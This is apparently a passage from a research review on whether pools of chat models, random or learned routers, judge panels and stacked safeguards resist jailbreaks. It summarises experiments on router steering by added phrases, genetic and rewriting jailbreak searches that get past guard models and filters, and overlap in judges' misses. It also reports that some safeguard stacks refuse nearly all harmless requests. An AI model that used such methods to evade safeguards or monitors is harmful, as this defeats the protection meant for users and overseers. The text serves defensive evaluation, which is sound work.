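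No one has tested this safeguard against an adaptive attacker. Cai and colleagues write out the objective such an attacker would use, making the large model comply while keeping the draft model's answers safe, but they don't run the search. They argue that a token-by-token search would be difficult because the two models split text into different tokens. That argument doesn't cover an attacker who rewrites prompts in ordinary words and looks only at the replies, because this kind of attack doesn't need shared tokens.

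### What a pool costs

An eight-model pool makes eight calls for every query, including harmless ones, and then scores the answers. The slowest model sets the waiting time, so Chen and colleagues suggest considering speed when choosing models. A company that rents its models also sends every user's query to several other companies.

A random router makes only one call per query, but it sends some harmful queries to its weakest member. *RerouteGuard* (Zhang, Xu and colleagues, 2026) compared GPT-4o with the open model Mixtral-8x7B on 250 prompts, consisting of 50 plain harmful requests and four jailbreak versions of each. GPT-4o scored 10.4 and Mixtral 76.0, apparently the percentage of prompts that drew a harmful answer. A router that split queries evenly between them would have a rate of about 43%. Sending only 10% of queries to Mixtral would raise the rate from 10.4% to 17%. An attacker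 who sent 20 queries to that router would have an 88% chance of reaching Mixtral at least once.

Random routing also makes answers to harmless questions uneven. Zhang and colleagues report that GPT-4o scored 58 on 100 grade-school math problems and Mixtral scored 14, so a router that split questions evenly between them would score about 36. A user who asked the same question twice could get a right answer and then a wrong one. If the router draws a new model for each message, style or ability might also change mid-conversation. An operator can avoid most of this by using only models of similar quality, but then the router no longer saves money by sending easy questions to a cheap model.

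No random mix can have less average harm than the safest single model, but Bhatti and Vaddina (2026), in *False Floors*, found that the least harmful of 44 models refused harmless requests 1.62 times as often as the median model. For an operator who cares about both harm and refusals, a mix can offer a compromise that no member provides. For example, if a strict model gives harmful answers to 2% of attacks and refuses 20% of harmless questions, and a lenient one has rates of 10% and 4%, an even mix has rates of 6% and 12%. This is a reasonable use of a router, though it does not protect against jailbreaks that work on both models.

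An operator may also misjudge which model is safest. Bhatti and Vaddina chose the least harmful of the 44 models on some categories of harmful request, then tested it on the remaining categories. It gave harmful answers 11.3% of the time, while in each test some other model in the pool gave none. A random mix would keep the operator from relying on one bad choice, but its harm rate would be the average of all the models, including the worst.

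### Routers that read the query

Unlike a random router, the routers that companies use to save money read each query and predict which model should answer it. Zhang and colleagues give GPT-5's router as an example and cite an estimate that it saves OpenAI about $1.86 billion a year.

Learned routers can be worse for safety than a random draw. *How Robust Are Router-LLMs?* (2025) reports that when learned routers chose between GPT-4o and the much weaker Mistral-7B, they sent most prompts from a set of harmful requests to Mistral-7B. An even random split would have sent half of them to GPT-4o. Attackers can also steer these routers. Zhang and colleagues describe a reported case in which a short phrase added to a harmful query made GPT-5's router pass it to a faster and less secure model, which then complied. In their own tests, added text also changed routers' choices, although the attacks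 worked best at pushing queries towards the stronger and more expensive model.

A random router doesn't use the wording of the query to choose a model, so no added phrase can affect the choice. This is probably its clearest advantage over a learned router, but a service that always runs its strongest model shares it.

### The test that is missing

Apparently no published experiment has tested a random router over separately trained chat models with an attacker who optimizes prompts against it. A company could choose models at random for safety without announcing it, so the published research is a poor guide to whether any company does.

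One transfer experiment, the 2023 suffix search against several open models, lowers the sum of the models' losses, which is nearly the same as attacking a router that splits queries evenly among them. Such joint searches jailbroke eight vision-language models but mostly failed on two Llama 2 models, perhaps only because the text search was weak.

A direct test would have to give the attacker the same budget against the router as against each member alone. It would then compare the success rate of the best prompt found against the router with that of the best prompt found against the strongest member. If the router's rate isn't lower, the operator should run the strongest member alone. The test should also report success over many tries.

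Random routing might slow down an attacker who can see only the replies. If a prompt always breaks one of three models and never the other two, a single try fails two times in three, so the attacker might discard a useful prompt. Sending each prompt five times reduces the chance that every try fails to 13%, but takes five times as many queries. Nobody has measured how much this slows real attacks, and any successful try still gives the attacker a harmful answer.

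Hiding which model replies may offer some protection on its own. Bhatti and Vaddina studied prompt injection and distinguished an attacker who knows which model will answer from one who must use the same attack on the whole pool. The attacker who knew the model reduced how often GPT-5.4 showed signs of noticing the injected instructions by 19.6 percentage points. The other models' rates were already too low to fall further. These rates measure whether a model notices an attack rather than whether it complies, so they are weak evidence of how well secrecy protects against jailbreaks. An attacker may also be able to tell which model wrote a reply if the models have recognizable styles.

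## Tests of judge panels and stacked safeguards

No attack on a random router over chat models has been published, so the nearest evidence comes from systems that combine models or safeguards for other purposes. Some researchers compare the ordinary mistakes of different language models. Others put several safeguards around one model, or ask several models to judge the same input, and count how often they all fail together. Tests of stacks in which any safeguard can block a prompt are most relevant to pools in which any model can veto an answer.

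### Ordinary mistakes

Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025), in *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, compared the answers of 71 models to about 14,000 multiple-choice questions from a public leaderboard. When two models were both wrong, they gave the same wrong answer 60% of the time on average. Random picks among the three wrong options would match 33% of the time. On a second leaderboard, with 349 models and mostly ten options per question, the rate was 42%, compared with 13% by chance.

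Models from the same company or with the same base architecture agreed more often, as did more accurate models, even when they differed in company and architecture. One pair, from the companies Google and Writer, gave the same wrong answer on 99.9% of the questions that both got wrong, although Kim and colleagues know of no announced link between the two. An operator could therefore unknowingly put two near-copies in a pool.

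These rates cover only questions that both models got wrong, so they don't show how often two models fail on the same questions, which is what matters for a veto. They are more relevant to votes among many possible answers, where wrong models do less harm if they choose different wrong answers. When models vote on whether to comply with a request, there is only one wrong verdict, so wrong models always agree.

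Kim and colleagues also used some models as judges, which marked an answer correct if it matched their own. The judges overrated models weaker than themselves, especially models from the same company, because the judges and those models shared some wrong answers. A filter that uses a language model to score a pool's answers could similarly miss errors it shares with the models in the pool.

Forecasts come closer to measuring whether models fail together. In *The Oracle's Fingerprint*, Spiro (2026) asked GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet and Gemini 1.5 Pro for the probability of 568 events whose outcomes were already known. A model's error on each event was its probability minus the outcome (1 if the event happened, 0 if it didn't). The errors of GPT-4o and Claude had a correlation of 0.82, and Gemini's errors correlated with theirs at 0.75 and 0.74. The models might have learned some outcomes in training,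 so Spiro repeated the analysis without the 27% of questions that all three had answered correctly with extreme confidence. The average correlation went from 0.77 to 0.78.

Spiro concludes that the three models are almost a single forecaster, but the correlation between their errors probably exaggerates how much they have in common. Every model's error is calculated from the same outcome, so a surprising event makes all of them wrong in the same direction. Two forecasters who gave every event a 50% chance would have perfectly correlated errors, even if they had nothing else in common. The models are also about two years old.

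### When every model is wrong

A more useful number for a pool is how often all its members fail on the same query. Josef Chen (2026), in *When Does Combining Language Models Help?*, calls this rate β. When every member is wrong, any answer picked from theirs is wrong too, so no router or vote can be right more than 1 − β of the time. For jailbreaks, β is the share of prompts that break every member. A system that lets any member veto a response fails on exactly those prompts, while a majority vote or a random router fails on those and possibly others.

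Chen measured β on up to 67 models from 21 providers, including GPT-5.5, Claude Opus 4.8 and Gemini 3.1 Pro.

| Task | Queries that every model got wrong | β |
|---|---|---|
| Math, open-ended (67 models) | 17 of 330 | 5.2% |
| Harder math, open-ended (67 models) | 13 of 298 | 4.4% |
| Competitive programming (18 models) | 5 of 63 | 7.9% |
| Graduate science, multiple choice (52 models) | 0 of 130 | 0% |
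| The same science questions, open-ended | 10 of 79 | 12.7% |

On the science questions, the results depended on the question format. On a multiple-choice test, a model that guesses at random is still right some of the time, and among 52 models at least one usually will be. The counts are small, and the 95% interval for the first row is 3.0% to 8.1%. Some of these cases may not be real failures, because a faulty answer key or a grader that can't parse an unusual answer would also mark every model wrong.

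Correlations between pairs of models don't determine β, as the earlier example of two prompt sets with the same r showed. Chen proves that this holds for any pool of three or more models.

Many researchers fill this gap by assuming a statistical model of the errors. *Don't Always Pick the Highest-Performing Model* (2026), for example, gives each language model a hidden score, and the language model errs when its score crosses a threshold. In the simplest case, the score combines a factor shared by all the language models with noise specific to that one. Chen fitted this kind of statistical model to the correlations measured on the first set of math problems. It predicted that all 67 language models would fail on 2.1% of the problems. The observed rate was 5.2%, about 2.5 times as high (90% interval 1.7 to 3.4). Giving each pair its own correlation raised the prediction only to 2.3%.

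The prediction was right for two models, but the gap grew as models were added. Chen attributes this to a few problems that every model fails on, like the one prompt in 17 that broke every member in the earlier example. The size of the gap depends on the statistics used, though. An earlier version of Chen's analysis used a cruder measure of correlation and found a 32-fold gap, which Chen now calls spurious.

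In Chen's voting tests on a hard set of questions, majority votes of three models were on average 10 percentage points less accurate than the best of the three, because two weak models could outvote a strong one. Combining different models helped only when they were about equally accurate, and then it beat combining repeated answers from the single best model by just 2.7 points on average. Errors in the repeated answers had a correlation of 0.80, compared with 0.42 between different models.

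None of these mistakes came from an attack. Jailbreaks might produce a different pattern because an attacker can look for the prompts that break every model and use only those, whereas a benchmark presents every question once. A β of 5% could therefore be harmless in ordinary use and still leave the pool open to attack.

Jailbreaks and ordinary mistakes also have different causes. A model gets a math problem wrong because it lacks some ability, but a jailbroken model often has the ability to answer and fails to refuse. A more capable model may be easier to break with some prompts, as GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 were with questions in Zulu. Companies may also differ more in how they train models to refuse than in what they teach them about math. Jailbreaks could therefore be more or less correlated across models than ordinary mistakes, and only tests under attack can show which.

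### Seven safeguards around one model

Alotaibi and Ahmed (2026), in *How Diverse Are Layered Safeguards?*, ran such a test on safeguards. They put seven of them around Vicuna-7B and tried to draw out answers to 100 harmful requests:

- Two filters look for odd text in the prompt, one using the likelihood that Vicuna assigns to the words and the other a simple count of unusual tokens.
- Two probes, which are small classifiers, read Vicuna's internal activations at different depths.
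- A guard model with 8 billion parameters classifies the prompt and the answer as harmful or harmless.
- A system prompt encourages Vicuna to refuse.
- An aggregator, the SmoothLLM design, runs several slightly altered copies of the prompt and returns an answer from the majority.

The main attack is a genetic search that combines fluent sentences into a prompt, and the attacker knows which safeguard is in use. The search ran three times against each safeguard and three times against Vicuna alone. A language model graded the answers, and a human checked many of the hard cases.

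Alotaibi and Ahmed argue that people confuse three quantities when they ask whether safeguards fail together. The first is how often the same request gets past each safeguard when the attacker can use a different prompt for each. If one prompt for a harmful request gets past the filter and another gets past the guard model, the attacker can beat either safeguard alone, but a system that runs both may still block both prompts. The second is how often the same prompt gets past both safeguards, which is the joint failure in the identity given earlier for two models with a veto. The third is how often an attacker beats the assembled system, which is what a defender ultimately cares about. The first two don't determine the third, because the attacker can search for prompts that suit the whole combination.

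To measure whether the safeguards failed on the same requests, Alotaibi and Ahmed recorded which of the 100 requests the attack got past each safeguard and calculated the correlation for every pair of safeguards. They needed a baseline because the search is random and some requests are easier than others, so they also compared three runs of the attack on Vicuna with no safeguard. The average correlation between the requests that succeeded in different runs was 0.620.

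No pair of safeguards clearly exceeded this baseline. The 15 pairs that don't include the guard model had correlations between 0.488 and 0.646. Five were above the baseline of 0.620, but by at most 0.026, and the uncertainty on a typical pair was more than ten times that amount. Attacking two different safeguards therefore gave about as much overlap as attacking the same undefended model twice. A correlation of 0.6 is still high, so this doesn't mean that the safeguards fail independently.

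Most of the overlap came from the requests themselves. When Alotaibi and Ahmed adjusted for how easily each request succeeded against Vicuna without a safeguard, the average correlation for the 15 pairs fell from 0.585 to 0.171, a drop of 71%. This is close to what Eckhardt and Lee's account of difficulty implies. The drop was smaller in two other settings, at 48% with a different attack and 34% when Llama-2-7B-Chat replaced Vicuna. On Llama 2 the attack succeeded on only about 15 requests in 100, too few to give a reliable baseline.

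Alotaibi and Ahmed ran all seven safeguards on the same 800 attack prompts and got a misleading result that could also turn up in pools. The likelihood filter and one of the probes had a correlation of 1.000 because neither blocked a single prompt, so Vicuna answered exactly as it would have alone. Two more safeguards changed almost nothing. Without scores for the undefended model on the same prompts, the perfect correlation would have looked like a shared weakness, and the four safeguards would have looked like closely related defenses.

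### What the assembled system stopped

A defender who tests each safeguard separately can predict the whole system's attack success rate from the share of requests that got past every safeguard. Alotaibi and Ahmed compared this prediction with the results of direct attacks on the assembled system. The table shows attack success rates in percent.

| Safeguards | Predicted from separate tests | Measured on the whole system | Strongest safeguard alone |
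|---|---|---|---|
| All seven | 2 | 2 | 3 |
| Six, without the guard model | 47 | 57 | 65 |
| Two text filters | 65 | 72 | 72 |
| Two probes | 67 | 75 | 73 |
| One probe and the system prompt | 67 | 76 | 73 |
| Token filter and aggregator | 59 | 66 | 65 |

With the guard model in place, too few attacks succeeded for a comparison. In every other row, the system let through more attacks than predicted. No pair did better than its stronger member alone, and six safeguards together improved on the strongest by only about seven points.

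Alotaibi and Ahmed attribute the gap to interactions between safeguards, such as one changing the text that the next one receives. The gap for the two probes has a simpler explanation. Neither probe blocked anything under this attack, so testing them separately amounted to attacking plain Vicuna twice. The attack succeeded on plain Vicuna 74% of the time, and two runs with a correlation of 0.62 would both succeed on 0.74² + 0.62 × 0.74 × 0.26 ≈ 67% of requests, which matches the prediction in the table. A search that fails on a request in one run may succeed in the next, so requiring success in several runs makes any system look safer than it is. A defender who attacked each pool member once and counted the requests that succeeded on all of them would make the same error.

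The guard model did best of the seven against the genetic search, cutting attack success from 74% to 3%. The aggregator cut it to 65%, and the others made no clear difference. Alotaibi and Ahmed then tried an attack in which a language model reads each reply and rewrites the prompt. Using about 24 prompts per request instead of 720, this attack succeeded 22% of the time against plain Vicuna and 19% of the time against the guard model. The guard model recognizes the stock framing sentences that the genetic search uses, but the rewriting attack makes the request itself look harmless. Testing only against the genetic search would therefore have overstated the guard model's protection.

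A search aimed at several versions of a prompt may also find stronger jailbreaks. On Llama 2, prompts optimized against the plain model broke it on 15% of requests. Prompts optimized against the aggregator had to work on several altered copies at once, and they broke the plain model on 42%. The second search started from the first one's results, so the extra searching explains some of the difference. Still, an attacker who optimizes against a whole pool might similarly find prompts that work better on each member.

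The seven safeguards made the system less useful to ordinary users because, in tests, it refused most harmless requests. Vicuna alone refused 8 of 100 harmless requests written to resemble the harmful ones. Combining the refusals of the separate safeguards predicts 60, but the assembled system refused 83, including 23 that no single safeguard refused. On a separate set of 400 harmless prompts, it refused 398.

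These results cover two small, old models and single messages rather than conversations. The grading was also noisy. The human annotator, one of the authors, counted more answers as harmful than the automatic grader did, but using the human labels did not change the conclusion about the baseline.

### Fixed rules and model judges

Every safeguard in that study protected the same model, and most of them received the prompt text in the same form. *Evaluate the Stack, Not the Layer* (Yang, 2026) compared safeguards that work in more clearly different ways. They checked the actions of AI agents, such as a command that deletes a database, before those actions run.

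The stack has 174 fixed rules, which match patterns in the text of an action, and four language models acting as judges, one from OpenAI and three from Anthropic. Each layer can allow an action, warn about it, block it or send it to a person for review. Of the 1,119 test actions, 560 should have been blocked.

Two of the judges each missed 10.5% of those 560 actions. Both judges missed the same 5.2% of actions, compared with the 1.1% expected if their misses were independent. The rules missed 13.4%, and 1.3% got past both the rules and one of these judges, close to the 1.4% expected under independence. An action sent for review counts as caught in these figures.

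Yang turns such results into a number of equivalent layers:

n = ln(joint miss rate) / ln(g)

where g is the geometric mean of the layers' own miss rates. Two independent layers give n = 2. The two judges above give ln(0.052)/ln(0.105) ≈ 1.3, so the second judge adds about a third of what an independent one would. With reviews counted as misses, any two judges were worth between 1.2 and 1.4 layers, and the rules with any judge between 1.9 and 2.1. In terms of correlation, pairs of judges had values between 0.33 and 0.60, while pairs of rules and a judge stayed between −0.03 and 0.05.

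Using judges from different companies made little difference. Yang added a judge from DeepSeek, a Chinese company, on 431 of the actions. Its misses correlated at 0.40 to 0.50 with those of the other four judges, about the same as for two judges from one company. This is perhaps the most discouraging result for a pool of chat models, since mixing companies is the most obvious way to add variety.

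Yang also measured what a new layer catches when three judges are already in place. The table shows the total new catches across the four ways of choosing those three judges, with reviews counted as misses.

| Layer added | Its own miss rate | Actions caught that the three judges had missed |
|---|---|---|
| Fourth judge | 13.3% | 22 |
| Fixed rules | 13.9% | 86 |
| Fixed rules plus a set of cloud-computing rules | 11.1% | 86 |
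| A crude list of 50 patterns | 85.7% | 9 |

On their own, the rules and the fourth judge missed about the same number of actions, but the rules caught almost four times as many of the actions that the three judges had let through. Adding cloud rules made the rule layer more accurate but did not improve the combined system, because the judges had already caught every new action the rules stopped. If actions sent for review count as caught, the rules' lead over the fourth judge shrinks to 31 against 21. How much a layer helps therefore depends on whether a person is available to review those actions.

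Other results weaken the general case for adding rules. The rules missed 53% of 87 actions that should have been blocked in areas they were not written for. On another research team's collection of risky commands, every layer missed most cases, and the rules were only about halfway between full overlap with the judges and independence. Yang also tested whether the rules and judges were independent and could not establish that they were. Difficulty explained between 32% and 62% of the judges' shared misses, depending on how Yang measured it.

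Nobody attacked this stack either. An attacker who knows the rules can write an action that matches none of them, and the rules then add no protection. Similarly, the likelihood filter in Alotaibi and Ahmed's stack blocked every prompt with a suffix found by search but none of the 100 fluent prompts from the genetic search. Two safeguards that fail on different inputs in one test may therefore both fail on inputs an attacker chooses later.

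Yang requested Claude Opus 5, but the service ran Claude Opus 4.8 for 50 of 112 batches of actions. In 36 of those batches, only the model name logged with each call showed the switch. The models in a rented pool could change in the same way, which could make earlier measurements of their overlap out of date.

### More judges, worse detection

A judge must catch attacks and also let harmless prompts through. In *Prompt Attack Detection with LLM-as-a-Judge and Mixture-of-Models*, Le, Goh and Tang (2026) tested combinations of up to four judges on both tasks. They work for GovTech, the Singapore government's technology agency, which uses a single model as a judge to protect public-service chatbots.

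Le and colleagues tested their judges on 770 harmless prompts and 159 attacks. They picked the harmless prompts by hand from real chatbot traffic and included some that are easy to mistake for attacks. The attacks came from a language model that repeatedly rewrote its prompts. Each judge scores a prompt from 0 to 1, and the prompt is classified as an attack if the weighted sum of the scores is above a threshold. Le and colleagues chose the weights and threshold on four fifths of the prompts and measured the result on the rest, repeating this so that each fifth served once as the test set.

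The reported score is F1, which combines the share of attacks that the system flags with the share of flagged prompts that are attacks. A perfect detector scores 1. For each size of combination, the table gives the best score and the number of combinations that scored higher than every smaller combination of their own members.

| Judges combined | Best F1 score | Combinations that improved |
|---|---|---|
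| One | 0.880 | |
| Two | 0.896 | 4 of 10 |
| Three | 0.901 | 2 of 10 |
| Four | 0.899 | 0 of 5 |

Choosing judges by company would have been a poor strategy here. GPT-5.1 was the best single judge, and the best pair was GPT-5.1 and GPT-5-mini, which are from the same company. Adding Claude Haiku 4.5 to that pair gave the best trio. Claude Haiku 4.5 and Gemini 2.0 Flash-Lite, which are from different companies, scored almost three points lower as a pair than Claude Haiku 4.5 did alone.

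Le and colleagues suggest that more judges add conflicting signals. Overfitting probably contributes too. A weighted sum could ignore a useless judge by giving it almost no weight, but the weights came from a limited set of attacks and may not suit the remaining ones. Most of the differences are tiny. With 159 attacks, a change of 0.005 in the score corresponds to one or two prompts, so the ranking of the best trio over the best pair isn't reliable. Any benefit from extra judges in this test was small, and each additional judge requires another model call.

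This is consistent with Yang's finding that adding a layer always catches at least as much. Yang counted only misses, and adding a member to a veto can never increase them. Adding one to a weighted sum can, and a veto's extra catches come with more false alarms. Le and colleagues attacked the chatbots rather than the judges, so their test also doesn't cover attackers who search for prompts that fool all the judges.

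### From safeguards to answering models

For a pool of answering models, Alotaibi and Ahmed's three quantities correspond to different attackers. If the attacker knows which model will reply, as with a service that keeps each user on one model, the relevant question is whether the same request can succeed on every model, even if each model needs a different prompt. If the attacker must send one prompt to all the models, as with a veto, the question is whether a single prompt succeeds on all of them. If the attacker can search against the pool as a whole, the whole pool has to be tested. The transfer tests in the earlier sections measure shared prompts, and the missing router experiment would measure the whole system.

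Their baseline is also worth copying. A correlation of 0.6 between two chat models is hard to interpret unless we know how well one of them agrees with itself across two runs of the same attack. If that figure is also about 0.6, the second model may add little, but if it is 0.95, the two models probably fail on different prompts.

A pool of chat models is more like Yang's panel of judges than like a judge paired with fixed rules, because all its members are large language models trained in similar ways. Yang's judges overlapped heavily even when they came from different companies, so an operator might stop more jailbreaks by adding a different kind of safeguard than by adding a fourth chat model. But a rule layer can't answer questions, so it can supplement the pool but not replace its members.

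The comparison with judges has limits, because judging a prompt and answering it are different tasks. To beat a model with a judge in front of it, a prompt must make the model comply and also look harmless to the judge. These goals can conflict, since a long role-play that makes the model comply may also be what the judge flags. To beat a pool with a veto, the prompt only has to make every member comply. A pool could therefore be easier to beat than a model with a separate judge, though the rewriting attack got past the guard model almost as often as it beat Vicuna with no safeguard.

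Safeguards that run in sequence can alter each other's input, which is how seven of them came to refuse 23 harmless requests that none refused alone. Models in a pool receive the same prompt separately. An operator can therefore save each model's answers to a fixed set of prompts and calculate how often any voting or veto rule would fail or wrongly refuse, apart from random variation between answers. The saved answers don't give the failure rate against an attacker who searches for new prompts.
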